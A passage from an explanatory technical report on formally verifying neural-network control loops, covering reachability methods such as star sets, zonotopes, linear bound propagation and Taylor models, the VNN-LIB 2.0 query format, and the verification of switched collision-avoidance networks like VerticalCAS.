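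Splitting the starting box into smaller boxes tightens the bounds. If a tool divides the box into quarters at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, the ReLU no longer switches in two of them, and the linear bounds there are exact. The lower bound on the speed over all four quarters improves from $-2$ to $-1.5$, and only the quarter with positive offset and negative speed still needs tighter bounds. Repeating this where the bounds are too loose is called branch and bound. Each linear-bound computation takes about as much computing as one gradient computation in training, so α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of small boxes at once on a graphics processor. The number of boxes needed can still grow quickly with the number of state variables.

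The differences in the table also appear on real networks. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, checked whether any of the 45 ACAS Xu networks ever report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They found that 42 of the networks never do.

| Method | Networks proved safe | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 42 | 1,371 |
| Single star | 29 | 52 |
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 |

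A method that used the triangle's upper line and only one of its lower lines did better than zonotopes but worse than the single star. These results are weak evidence about today's linear-bound tools, because those tools also tune $\lambda$ and split the input.

The single-star method spends most of its time solving linear programs to find each neuron's range. In *NNV 2.0*, Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues describe two ways to solve fewer of them. The first attaches a zonotope to each star to test quickly which neurons can switch at all. The second, the relaxed star, skips a chosen share of the linear programs and uses rougher ranges instead. The relaxed set always contains the single star, which contains the exact set (*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, 2026). On the same ACAS Xu property, skipping a quarter of the programs reduced the number of networks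 proved safe from 29 to 8, but reduced the running time only from 0.64 to 0.62 seconds.

### A plant with linear equations

If the plant is $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$, the step from one state set to the next adds no error at all, provided the state and the command use the same weights. Suppose the state is $c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ and the command is $\tilde c + \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde v_i$. The next state is then

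$$(Ac + B\tilde c) + \sum_i \alpha_i (Av_i + B\tilde v_i),$$

with the constraints of the command's star. In the example, the command on the positive side is $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, so the next state is $(0, -\alpha_1)$ and the vehicle is exactly on the track. On the negative side the command is 0 and the next state is $(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2, \alpha_2)$. These two stars give the first row of the comparison of methods.

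*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a car with automatic emergency braking. Fifty steps took 831 seconds with exact stars, whose number grew over time. Drawing a box around all the stars after each step cut this to 104 seconds. The error was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small for the last five. The boxes added little error because the tool drew them only once per step, and within each step the stars still linked the braking command to the speed and distance that caused it.

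### A plant with nonlinear, continuous equations

Drag in water grows roughly with the square of speed, so a realistic AUV model needs nonlinear differential equations. Many tools describe such motion with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an error interval.

Take a vehicle that coasts to a halt according to $\dot v = -v^2$, starting at a speed $v_0$ between 0.9 and 1.1. For times $t$ up to 0.1, a valid Taylor model is

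$$v(t) \in v_0 - v_0^2 t + v_0^3 t^2 + [-0.0015,\ 0].$$

At $t = 0.1$ this confines the speed to between 0.824 and 0.993, close to the true range of 0.826 to 0.991. The bounds are tight because all three terms contain the same $v_0$. Computing the range of each term separately and adding them up would give 0.784 to 1.033, which is about 50% too wide. The formula also holds at every moment before $t = 0.1$, so a proof based on it covers the motion between control steps.

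This equation has a known solution, which makes the error interval easy to check. The equations for most plants don't, so a tool has to find the interval another way. It rewrites the equation as $v(t) = v_0 - \int_0^t v(s)^2\,ds$, guesses an error interval and substitutes the polynomial plus that interval for $v(s)$ on the right-hand side. If the result lies within the polynomial plus the guessed interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true motion does too. If not, the tool tries a wider interval or a shorter time step.

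Another approach uses zonotopes. The tool divides each control step into many short intervals, replaces the equations in each interval with a linear approximation and adds a bound on the error. This takes more computation than a linear plant does. In a cruise-control problem, Tran and colleagues needed 9.6 seconds for a linear plant and about 346 seconds for a nonlinear one with the same starting speeds. The linear version was safe, but the nonlinear version was not. The two models differed by a small friction term, and the network had trained on the model without friction. Even an exact computation for the linear plant would not have shown that the version with friction was unsafe.

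The width limit of Taylor polynomials affects some plant equations as well as gates. Xie and Alanwar give the example of $1/(1+25x^2)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. With polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. Similar fractions appear in models of damping. Switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials doesn't help if the plant's equations are themselves polynomials, and in 280 paired runs on two such plants the enclosures were identical. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to the steps of a numerical integrator, so a guarantee about continuous motion would need an extra error term.

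### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The methods so far all propagate sets forward in time. A tool can also start from the unsafe set and compute which states might lead there. Suppose an offset of $-1.5$ metres or less is unsafe for the vehicle on the track. Its next offset is $\min(0, x_1 + x_2)$, so the states that lead to an unsafe offset are those with $x_1 + x_2 \le -1.5$. A solver that minimises and maximises each variable in turn would enclose these states in a box with both variables between $-1$ and $-0.5$.

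*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. It computes most of the steps forwards and the last few backwards. The loop is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set also avoids every state that the backward analysis marks as dangerous. Proving that the vehicle reaches a goal requires the reverse kind of approximation, a set that contains only states from which the vehicle is certain to reach the goal. The last forward set must lie inside this set.

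Backward sets tend to be very loose at first, because the solver has to cover the system's whole operating range. Akinwande and colleagues therefore run the solver again with the box it returns as the new range, and repeat this until the box stops shrinking much. For a model of aircraft attitude with six state variables, this reduced the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

The combined method saves time on some problems but not on others. The times below, in seconds, are for the largest controller tested on each plant. The forward analysis checks both requirements in one run, while the combined method needs a run for each.

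| Plant | Forward only | Combined, goal | Combined, unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

The combination clearly helps with the car, even when the two runs are added together. The cart problem is so easy that the extra work outweighs the benefit, and for the aircraft the combination helps only if the sole requirement is to avoid the unsafe states.

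### What the main tools use

The group that developed NNV includes several people who worked on the 2020 AUV study. The other four tools in the table were entered in the 2026 competition, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the methods these tools use.

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | Star sets, exact or approximate | Star sets if linear; CORA's zonotope methods if nonlinear |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | CORA's own set-based methods for linear and nonlinear plants |
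| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bound propagation | Taylor models, from the tool Flow* |
| immrax | Linear bound propagation | Intervals or polytopes that follow one trajectory of a larger system |

CORA can refine its approximation of individual neurons when the first result is too loose, and CROWN-Reach splits the set of starting states. In its simplest form, immrax treats the lower and upper limits of each state variable as the variables of a system twice the size. One simulated run of that larger system then bounds every run of the original. This is fast, but immrax currently models the network as updating its command continuously instead of once per control step, so it analyses a slightly different loop from the other tools.

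## How are the results for the separate components joined into one loop?

A tool that can bound a network and a plant must still combine these bounds at every control step. It can pass sets from one component to the next, bound several components together as a single function, or express each component's output as a formula in terms of the vehicle's state. This choice can matter more than how tightly the tool bounds each component.

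The options are easy to compare on the small loop in which boxes failed. Network 1 turns the state $x$ into $a = x$ and $b = \max(0, x)$, network 2 computes the command $u = \max(0, a) - b$, and the plant is $x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k)$. The command is always 0, so a state between $-1$ and 1 moves to one between $-0.5$ and 0.5.

### Passing sets from one component to the next

The simplest approach uses each component's output set as the next component's input set. For the AUV, a set of states gives a set of sonar outputs, then a set of raw steering values, a set of commands and finally a set of next states. The analysis can use a different method for each component, which helps if one network uses ReLUs and another uses sigmoids.

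Exact star sets lose no information from one component to the next, because each output star records which state led to which command. But the number of stars grows, and most tools eventually merge them into a hull.

Merging the sets after every network reduces computation, because each network then receives only one set. In the small loop, the hull of network 1's two pieces is a triangle, over which $u$ ranges from $-0.5$ to 0. If the tool passes only this range to the plant, it loses the relation between $u$ and $a$, and the computed next state lies between $-1$ and 0.5, although the lower limit should be $-0.5$. Since $a$ equals $x$, the tool could instead compute $0.5a + u$ over the triangle, which gives exactly $-0.5$ to 0.5. A hull taken in the middle of a step therefore adds less error if it includes the state as well as the signals, but the extra variables require more computation.

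Merging only at the end of each control step avoids this problem. The next step depends only on the new state, so the tool can discard the sonar outputs and commands without loss. Merging can still lose the shape of the set of states. Suppose a vehicle starts 4 metres short of an obstacle's centre and up to 5 metres to the left or right of the line through it. The controller moves the vehicle forward by a distance equal to its sideways offset, which two ReLUs can compute as $\max(0, y) + \max(0, -y)$. After one step, the possible positions form a V with an arm on each side of the obstacle. They are all at least 2.8 metres from the centre, so the vehicle stays out of a forbidden zone with a radius of 2 metres.

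An exact analysis produces one piece for each arm of the V and proves that the vehicle avoids the obstacle. The hull of the two pieces fills in the V and contains the obstacle. A tool that checks the pieces against the forbidden zone before merging them would still prove this step safe. But the next step would start from a set that includes positions inside the obstacle, and the proof would fail there. Merging only pieces that lie close together would avoid this, but the tool would have to keep more than one set.

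A tool that never merges gets the exact reachable set if the networks use only ReLUs and the plant is linear. It doesn't have to store every piece separately. For an input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, the following constraints describe $y = \max(0, z)$ exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le \mu h, \quad y \le z - (1-\mu)\,l, \quad \mu \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints force $y = z$ when $\mu = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $\mu = 0$, so one switch $\mu$ represents both pieces of the ReLU function. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, which are sets with two-valued weights like $\mu$. It shows that a single hybrid zonotope can represent a whole ReLU network exactly, and it computes exact reachable sets for feedback loops.

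With one switch per hidden neuron, the AUV's three networks would add at most 184 switches per control step, or 1,840 in ten steps. That many switches can be stored easily, whereas the number of separate pieces could be too large to store. Checking whether the set touches the unsafe states can still be hard, because a solver may need to try a large share of the possible switch settings.

The usual compromise is to merge at the end of the control step. The AUV study did this, and so did the faster version of the emergency-braking analysis by Tran and colleagues, which lost almost no accuracy.

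### Bounding the whole step as one function

Another option is to leave out the intermediate sets. Li and colleagues explain that the verifier α,β-CROWN accepts any function that the user can write as a computation graph, a diagram of elementary operations with no cycles. The operations include the usual network layers as well as multiplication, division, sines, cosines and square roots. The equations of a discrete-time plant can therefore go into the same graph as the networks.

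For each operation, the tool needs a linear function below it and one above it. Suppose the plant multiplies the vehicle's speed $v$ by the sine $s$ of its heading to get its sideways speed. If $l_v$ and $l_s$ are the lowest values of $v$ and $s$, then $(v - l_v)(s - l_s)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

$$vs \ \ge\ l_s v + l_v s - l_v l_s,$$

which is linear in $v$ and $s$. For a speed between 1 and 2 metres per second and a sine between 0 and 0.5, the right-hand side is just $s$. A similar inequality gives $vs \le 2s$. The bounds keep the sideways speed tied to the heading, so it doesn't become an independent interval from 0 to 1.

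In the small loop, the next state is $0.5x + \max(0, a) - b$. For an upper bound, the tool replaces $\max(0, a)$ with its upper line, $(x+1)/2$, and $b$ with a lower line, $\lambda x$:

$$x(k+1) \ \le\ 0.5x + \frac{x+1}{2} - \lambda x \ =\ (1-\lambda)x + 0.5.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the upper bound is 0.5, which is exact. The corresponding lower bound is $\lambda x - 0.5$, which is exact with $\lambda = 0$. The state $x$ affects the next state through $a$, through $b$ and directly through the plant. Backward propagation adds the coefficients from all three routes before it uses the range of $x$, so they can cancel.

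Leaving the plant out of the graph can loosen the bounds on the next state. The best constant bounds on $u$ from these lines are $-0.5$ and 0.5, which the tool obtains with $\lambda = 0.5$. Adding the separate range of $0.5x$ then gives a next state between $-1$ and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the upper bound on $u$ is $-0.5x + 0.5$. This bound reaches 1, but its slope cancels the plant's $0.5x$, so the next state is at most 0.5. The tightest constant bounds on the command therefore may not give the tightest bounds on the next state, and a tool has to take the plant into account to choose the right slope.

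The table gives the range of the state in the small loop for each method. Every method encloses the state in an interval after each step.

| How the tool joins the components | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Box between the networks | −1.5 to 1.5 | −7.6 to 7.6 |
| Hull between the networks, only the command's range passed to the plant | −1 to 0.5 | −0.26 to 0.03 |
| Two networks as one function, plant separate | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
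| Networks and plant as one function | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Exact pieces, merged after each step | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

Over five steps, the hull gives a tighter result than joining the two networks, even though it handles each network separately. Joining the networks therefore does not always tighten the result. The hull happens to suit this loop because it keeps both lower lines of the ReLU, while linear bounds keep only one.

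### Bounding several steps at once

α,β-CROWN takes a box as its input domain. Someone who calls it once per control step therefore has to enclose the state in a box each time, and this alone can ruin the analysis even if the bounds for every single step are perfect. Suppose the plant turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step. A square with half-width 1, once turned, needs a box with half-width 1.41. That box, turned again, needs one with half-width 2. After eight steps the half-width is 16, but the original square has made one full turn and is back where it started.

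The remedy is to combine the steps before computing any bounds. If $g$ is one whole step of the loop, the state after $T$ steps is

$$x(T) = g(g(\cdots g(x(0)) \cdots)),$$

and the tool bounds this expression directly over the starting set. In the rotation example, the eight turns together leave every state unchanged, so the half-width is 1. Chen and colleagues call this one-shot analysis. For a loop made of networks, it means treating $T$ copies of the loop as one network that is $T$ times as deep.

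The proof that one-shot analysis cannot give looser bounds than step-by-step analysis compares the constraints each method uses. Many verification methods find a bound by minimising some quantity, such as one coordinate of the final state, subject to constraints that describe each layer. One-shot analysis uses the constraints of all the steps at once, while step-by-step analysis splits the problem at each intermediate state and keeps only the box found for that state. Any values that satisfy the one-shot constraints also satisfy the step-by-step ones, because their intermediate states lie inside the boxes. Step-by-step analysis therefore minimises over a set of values at least as large, so its minimum is either the same or lower, and a lower minimum is a looser bound.

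The argument works as long as the constraints for different layers share no auxiliary variables. It covers exact methods, linear programming and backward linear bound propagation. Chen and colleagues could not find an optimisation problem of this form that corresponds to forward propagation. In the test on a network that imitates a two-dimensional oscillator, forward propagation did better with step-by-step analysis, while backward propagation gave tighter bounds with one-shot analysis. A likely reason for the difference is that forward propagation fixes its linear functions early and cannot change them later, so restarting from a new box can help.

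One-shot analysis removes only the error from enclosing intermediate states. It still approximates each ReLU linearly, and a longer chain contains more ReLUs, so the bounds can become useless after a few steps. This happened in the test with a learned correction to the plant's equations.

Computing time is a larger problem. With linear programming, the tool computes a range for every hidden neuron, and the programs for neurons in the eighth copy of the network include the constraints from all seven earlier copies. This helps explain why eight steps took so long in the cart-and-pole test. Backward linear bounds are faster to compute. In the test with the learned correction, analyzing three steps together took 2.2 seconds, and analyzing them one by one took 1.0 second.

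Chen and colleagues recommend analysing as many steps together as time and memory allow. For example, a tool might bound steps 1 to 5 together, enclose the state once, and continue with steps 6 to 10. Cai and colleagues similarly analysed the emergency-braking car three steps at a time.

A better-fitting enclosure also helps. In the rotation example, an octagon with sides at multiples of 45 degrees follows the turning square exactly, so step-by-step analysis loses nothing. In Chen and colleagues' oscillator example, the gap between the two methods also shrank when they replaced four-sided enclosures with eight-sided ones. But every extra side requires another optimisation at each step, and in higher dimensions it is hard to know which sides are worth adding. A box for the AUV's eight state variables has 16 faces, and including the diagonal faces for every pair of variables would add 112 more.

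### Keeping the command tied to the state

A tool can also work through the loop component by component and still avoid lost dependencies, if it passes on a formula and not just a range. The linear example by Jafarpour and colleagues, in which the controller's output range alone was not enough, shows how much a formula adds. The plant and controller are

$$\dot x_1 = -2x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + u, \qquad u = -3x_1 - 3x_2,$$

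and the task is to find a box, with $x_1$ between $-\xi_1$ and $\xi_1$ and $x_2$ between $-\xi_2$ and $\xi_2$, that the state never leaves. It is enough to check that the motion on each edge never points outwards. On the edge where $x_1 = \xi_1$, the command plays no role. The largest possible value of $\dot x_1$ there is $-2\xi_1 + \xi_2$, so every method requires $\xi_1 \ge \xi_2/2$.

The methods differ on the edge where $x_2 = \xi_2$. A method that uses only the controller's overall range must allow $u$ to be as high as $3\xi_1 + 3\xi_2$. The upper bound on $\dot x_2$ is then $4\xi_1 + \xi_2$, which is positive for every box.

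A better method, which Jafarpour and colleagues call interconnection-based, computes the controller's range separately on each edge. On this edge, $u$ is at most $3\xi_1 - 3\xi_2$, so the bound becomes $4\xi_1 - 5\xi_2$. This bound accounts for the controller pushing back when $x_2$ is high, but the method still adds the worst cases of the $x_1$ in the plant and the $-3x_1$ in the command as if the two were unrelated.

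The interaction-based method substitutes the controller's formula into the plant's equations before finding the worst case. This gives $\dot x_2 = -2x_1 - 5x_2$, with a bound of $2\xi_1 - 5\xi_2$. The coefficient of $x_1$ is $|1 - 3| = 2$ instead of $|1| + |{-3}| = 4$.

| What the method knows about the command | Bound on $\dot x_2$ at the edge | For $\xi_1 = 2$, $\xi_2 = 1$ | Boxes it can prove |
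|---|---|---|---|
| Its overall range | $4\xi_1 + \xi_2$ | 9 | None |
| Its range on each edge | $4\xi_1 - 5\xi_2$ | 3 | $\xi_1/\xi_2$ from 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Its formula | $2\xi_1 - 5\xi_2$ | −1 | $\xi_1/\xi_2$ from 0.5 to 2.5 |

All three rows describe the same stable loop. For the box in the third column, the state always moves inwards at this edge, but only the method that uses the formula can prove it.

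A neural controller has no such simple formula, so Jafarpour and colleagues use the linear upper and lower bounds that CROWN computes for it. They combine these with bounds on the plant's partial derivatives, which play the role of the coefficients $1$ and $-2$ in the example. For a linear plant, they prove that the interaction-based bounds always lie within the interconnection-based ones. On a standard two-variable problem with a linear plant, their tool computed a final set of area 0.062 in 0.10 seconds. The best competing result at a similar speed had an area of 0.15 and took 0.21 seconds. When they gave all the tools more time, the areas were almost equal, at 0.0099 against 0.010.

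The advantage is less certain for nonlinear plants. In a test with a bicycle model that had to avoid an obstacle, the interaction-based method was more accurate at first, but became less accurate as the set grew and the derivative bounds loosened. Intersecting the results of both methods was more accurate than using either alone. Computing the derivative bounds one variable at a time improved accuracy further with little extra computation.

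The cancellation also assumes that the controller updates its command continuously as the state changes. The edge-by-edge method extends easily to a controller that holds its command until the next step, but the interaction-based method needs an additional bound on how far the state moves between steps.

Symbolic zonotopes, which Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri use, keep the link in a different way. Every weight in a zonotope has a label, and two signals that depend on the same weight keep the same label. In the small loop, let the state be $x = w_1$, with every weight between $-1$ and 1. A zonotope enclosure of network 1's ReLU gives $b = 0.5w_1 + 0.25 + 0.25w_2$, where $w_2$ stands for the approximation error. Network 2's ReLU gives $0.5w_1 + 0.25 + 0.25w_3$. Subtracting one from the other removes $w_1$ and leaves

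$$u = 0.25w_3 - 0.25w_2.$$

The command is then between $-0.5$ and 0.5, and the next state between $-1$ and 1. The labels remove the error from treating $a$ and $b$ as unrelated, but not the errors from approximating the two ReLUs. These two errors are always equal, but they have different labels. Polynotopes extend the idea from linear to polynomial expressions in the labelled weights. Polynomial expressions follow curved sets more closely but contain more terms.

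For plants with nonlinear differential equations, the corresponding method is to insert linear bounds on the network into a Taylor model. The model then expresses both the command and the current state as formulas in the starting state, so shared terms can cancel when the plant's equations combine the two.

### A learned plant with a learned controller

DiffReach, the tool that Shen and Chou built for their work with learned plants, handles loops in which the plant, the controller or both are networks. It writes the state as

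$$x = c + Az + r,$$

where $z$ is a list of variables that represent the uncertain starting state, and $r$ is an error that lies in a known interval. In some cases it adds a few quadratic terms. One control step then works as follows:

1. The tool puts the linear expression $c + Az + r$ in front of the controller as an extra layer, so that $z$ and $r$ become the network's inputs.
2. Linear bound propagation gives a lower and an upper bound on the command, with the same slope for both.
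3. Because the slopes agree, the command has the form $c' + Pz + r'$, in the same variables $z$ as the state.
4. The tool adds the command to the list of state variables, holds it constant, and computes the plant's motion up to the next control step.

Requiring equal slopes can loosen the bounds, but it loses no precision in the small loop. The bounds $-0.5x - 0.5$ and $-0.5x + 0.5$ on the command have the same slope, which cancels the plant's $0.5x$ and gives the exact range. If the plant is also a network, the tool bounds it the same way.

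Shen and Chou write that earlier combinations of Taylor models and linear bounds, such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically pass only intervals between the two. Jafarpour and colleagues list POLAR among the methods that compose formulas and so capture how the controller and plant interact. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so checking DiffReach's claimed difference from POLAR requires a direct comparison. But Shen and Chou's speed and tightness tests compare DiffReach with other tools.

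One of these tests shows the trade-off between one-shot and step-by-step analysis again. Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for ten steps from 128 starting sets, using a plant network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. CROWN, applied to all the steps jointly, gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. DiffReach lost little tightness because it passes a linear expression from step to step instead of a box. However, the network had random weights, so the test does not show how much tightness DiffReach would lose with a trained network.

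The next test used the known equations of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. DiffReach took about as long as immrax, which uses intervals, but produced much tighter sets. The sets from immrax grew without limit in up to 95% of cases, because intervals drop the links between variables and the loop needs many short steps.

The method also handles systems with many state variables. For six drones coupled by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables, 100 steps took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single drone. The computed ranges for the positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulation can only underestimate the true range, so the real excess is at most this large. The ranges were looser for a robot arm with ten joints, where those for the position of the hand were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the simulated ones in the two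 directions. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these figures to 1.53 and 1.44 but raised the time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

The method's main weakness appears over longer time spans. The table shows the median volume of the computed sets for a drone, divided by the volume that simulated runs covered.

| What the tool analysed | Original time span | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|
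| Learned plant, fixed sequence of commands | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| Learned controller, continuous motion | 1.86 | 18.6 |
| The same, with the starting set split into 8 | 1.92 | 6.24 |

The medians leave out runs for which the tool found no finite bound. For the learned controller, these made up 42% of long runs without splitting and 24% with it. The learned plant is the easier case here because it predicts a whole step at once, so the tool has no differential equation to follow. In neither case are both the controller and the plant networks. Shen and Chou use ordinary equations for the drone's continuous motion and learned ones only for tasks such as pushing. The table therefore gives little evidence of how fast errors would build up in a fully learned loop.

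DiffReach can also compute how a small change in a network's weights would change the size of the reachable sets. Shen and Chou use this in training by adding a penalty, the logarithm of one plus the total width of the sets, to the error that training usually minimises. Across 1,000 starting sets, the resulting networks had much tighter reachable sets than networks trained in the usual way and were only slightly less accurate.

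This improves a controller, because damping errors makes the actual loop steadier. With a plant model, however, training can make the model damp errors that the real object would amplify, and the proof would then be tight but misleading. Shen and Chou checked for this by simulating the true dynamics from 64 starting points in each set, and the tighter sets stayed close to these runs. The formal guarantee still covers only the learned model. Shen and Chou suggest widening the sets by a statistical bound on the model's error.

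The speed makes it possible to compute reachable sets while a robot is moving. In simulated tasks with large disturbances, a planner that penalised plans with large or unsafe reachable sets succeeded more often than one that ignored them. On a real robot arm, the planner ran about ten times per second, but Shen and Chou report only a demonstration, without a success rate.

### Writing the question down for a solver

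Trying several solvers on the same loop requires a common format for the verification query. In the standard language, VNN-LIB, a query specifies the property to check, and the networks are stored separately from the query in the ONNX format. Version 1.0 required the networks to be merged into one file, which is a particular handicap for loops. For ten control steps, the merged file contains ten copies of the controller, and a solver has to compute bounds for each copy from scratch. An error in the merging could also invalidate the proof.

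Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* on 14 December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its formal definition in May 2026. The query below is about one step of the small loop. A line with the version number goes before it.

```
(declare-network net1
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output S real [2]))

(declare-network net2
  (declare-input T real [2])
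  (declare-output U real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (== T[0] S[0]) (== T[1] S[1])))
(assert (or (> (+ (* 0.5 X[0]) U[0]) 0.5)
            (< (+ (* 0.5 X[0]) U[0]) -0.5)))
```

The two declarations give the number of inputs and outputs of each network, and the user tells the solver which ONNX file belongs to which name. The first assertion sets the range of the state. The next connects the networks by requiring the inputs of `net2` to equal the outputs of `net1`. The last describes a violation, in this case a next state outside the range from $-0.5$ to 0.5. The solver searches for values that satisfy all the assertions. None exist for this loop, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", which proves that the violation cannot occur.

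Writing `real` lets the solver treat the networks as functions of real numbers. Computers round their results, so a proof that relies on this might not hold for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues allow `real` because many existing solvers work this way, but they want the user to accept the risk explicitly. If the user writes `float32` instead, the proof must cover the network with its rounding errors.

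To cover a second control step, the user declares both networks again and marks each new declaration with `equal-to` and the name of the original. The solver can then reuse results from one copy for the other. A similar mark, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining.

The language has no construct for repetition, so a loop with two networks would need 40 declarations to cover 20 steps. It supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A linear plant therefore fits into an assertion, as in the query above, but a plant with sines would have to go into a model file, and one with differential equations needs a different kind of tool. Even with the equality between `T` and `S`, a solver that encloses `S` in a box and then analyses `net2` separately will lose the relation between the two signals and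 return an inconclusive result.

It is not clear which solvers accept queries with several networks. Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to the new standard, but they do not name the solvers. They also report that VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, would use the standard in 2026. Daggitt's announcement offers software for reading the format in C++, Python and Julia, and help with upgrading existing solvers. Even a solver that supports version 2.0 may not accept the query above, because the standard lets a solver declare that it handles only one network at a time. A user with several networks should check this first, and may still have to merge the files.

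## How well do tools cope with loops that switch between networks?

In a switched loop, the last command determines which network runs next. If a set of states can lead to several commands, a tool has to follow several networks at once. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues call this switching the largest novelty and challenge of ACAS Xu.

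### How a decision divides the set of states

The networks in these loops output a score for each possible command, and the system carries out the command with the best score (the highest in VerticalCAS, the lowest in ACAS Xu). The scores change continuously with the state, but the command can jump from a left turn to a right turn.

Suppose an AUV is heading towards an obstacle, and its offset $x$ to the right of the obstacle's centre is between −1 and 1 metre. A network gives "right" the score $x$ and "left" the score $-x$, and the vehicle moves 2 metres sideways in the direction with the higher score. After the move, the vehicle is unsafe if it is offset by less than 1.5 metres to either side. It always ends up 2 to 3 metres to one side, so it is safe.

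A tool that computes only the range of each score gets −1 to 1 for both, so it cannot rule out either command. It therefore considers both commands at every offset between −1 and 1. Moving right from these offsets leads to offsets between 1 and 3, some of which are unsafe, so the proof fails.

One remedy is to cut the set where the winner changes. Within a single exact star, the scores of a ReLU network are linear functions of the star's weights $\alpha$. The states in which command $i$ has the highest score are those that satisfy

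$$s_i(\alpha) \ge s_j(\alpha) \quad \text{for every } j,$$

and the tool only has to add these linear constraints to the star. Another remedy is to divide the starting set more finely. If the tool analyses the offsets from −1 to −0.1, from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1 separately, only the middle piece has two possible commands. Either command takes it 1.9 to 2.1 metres to one side, which is safe.

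For a whole loop, the tool keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a set of states $S$ and the last command $c$. At every control step it does the following for each pair:

1. It selects the network that belongs to $c$ and computes the scores over $S$.
2. It finds every command that could win. For each of these, it keeps the part of $S$ where that command wins, or all of $S$ if it cannot make the cut.
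3. It computes where the plant can go from each part under the new command, and checks the result against the unsafe set.
4. It stores each resulting set together with its new command.

Recording which command belongs to which set greatly reduces the number of sets a tool has to compute. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues give an example in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* with five possible commands, where each set leads to two of them. A tool that does not record the pairs has to try every combination and reaches 781,250 sets by the tenth step, compared with 512 for a tool that does.

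Even the figure of 512 sets comes from doubling the number at every step, so Clavière and colleagues limit the length of the list. When the list grows too long, their tool replaces the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest with one larger box, and repeats this until the list is short enough. It never joins boxes with different commands, because the command determines which network runs next. The limit therefore cannot be lower than the number of commands.

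### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

VerticalCAS can give a pilot nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" through "do not climb" and "do not descend" to orders to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. (Sasaki and colleagues give these rates in feet per second, which must be a mistake, since 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound.) It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 units and takes three inputs, which are the altitude difference, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally.

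In the benchmark, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft and 25 seconds away. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". The altitude difference must exceed 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds. The pilot has some freedom in how to follow an advisory. After an advisory to climb, for example, the upward acceleration may be $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity.

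The rule is supposed to hold for every acceleration the pilot could choose. Tools that cannot check all of these choices may instead assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Every tool that ran the benchmark in 2026 made such an assumption.

| Tool | Middle acceleration | Worst-case acceleration | Longest run (s) |
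|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved for 19.5 and 22.5, falsified for 25.5 and 28.5 | Proved for 19.5, falsified for the other three | 0.22 |
| CROWN-Reach | Same as CORA | Same as CORA | 0.39 |
| JuliaReach | Same as CORA | Not run | 0.02 |
| immrax | Not run | Not run | |

The tools' results agree on the cases they share, and the tools are fast enough. But neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports loops with several controllers, so their developers wrote custom algorithms for this one benchmark. Engineers who want to verify their own switched controller would also have to write custom algorithms.

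CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one advisory is possible, so it apparently never had to split a set by advisory in its three proofs, which is the hard part of switching. Each starting set is only 4 feet wide and has a single climb rate, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a tool can change networks over time.

The falsified cases also say less about the networks than they seem to. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a constant rate $a$ from the first second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at $v$ feet per second has an altitude difference of

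$$129 - vk + \tfrac{1}{2}ak^2$$

feet after $k$ seconds. The table gives the smallest value over the ten seconds.

| Descent rate (ft/s) | $a = g/4$ | $a = 7g/24$ | $a = g/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 106.1 | 108.8 | 111.5 |
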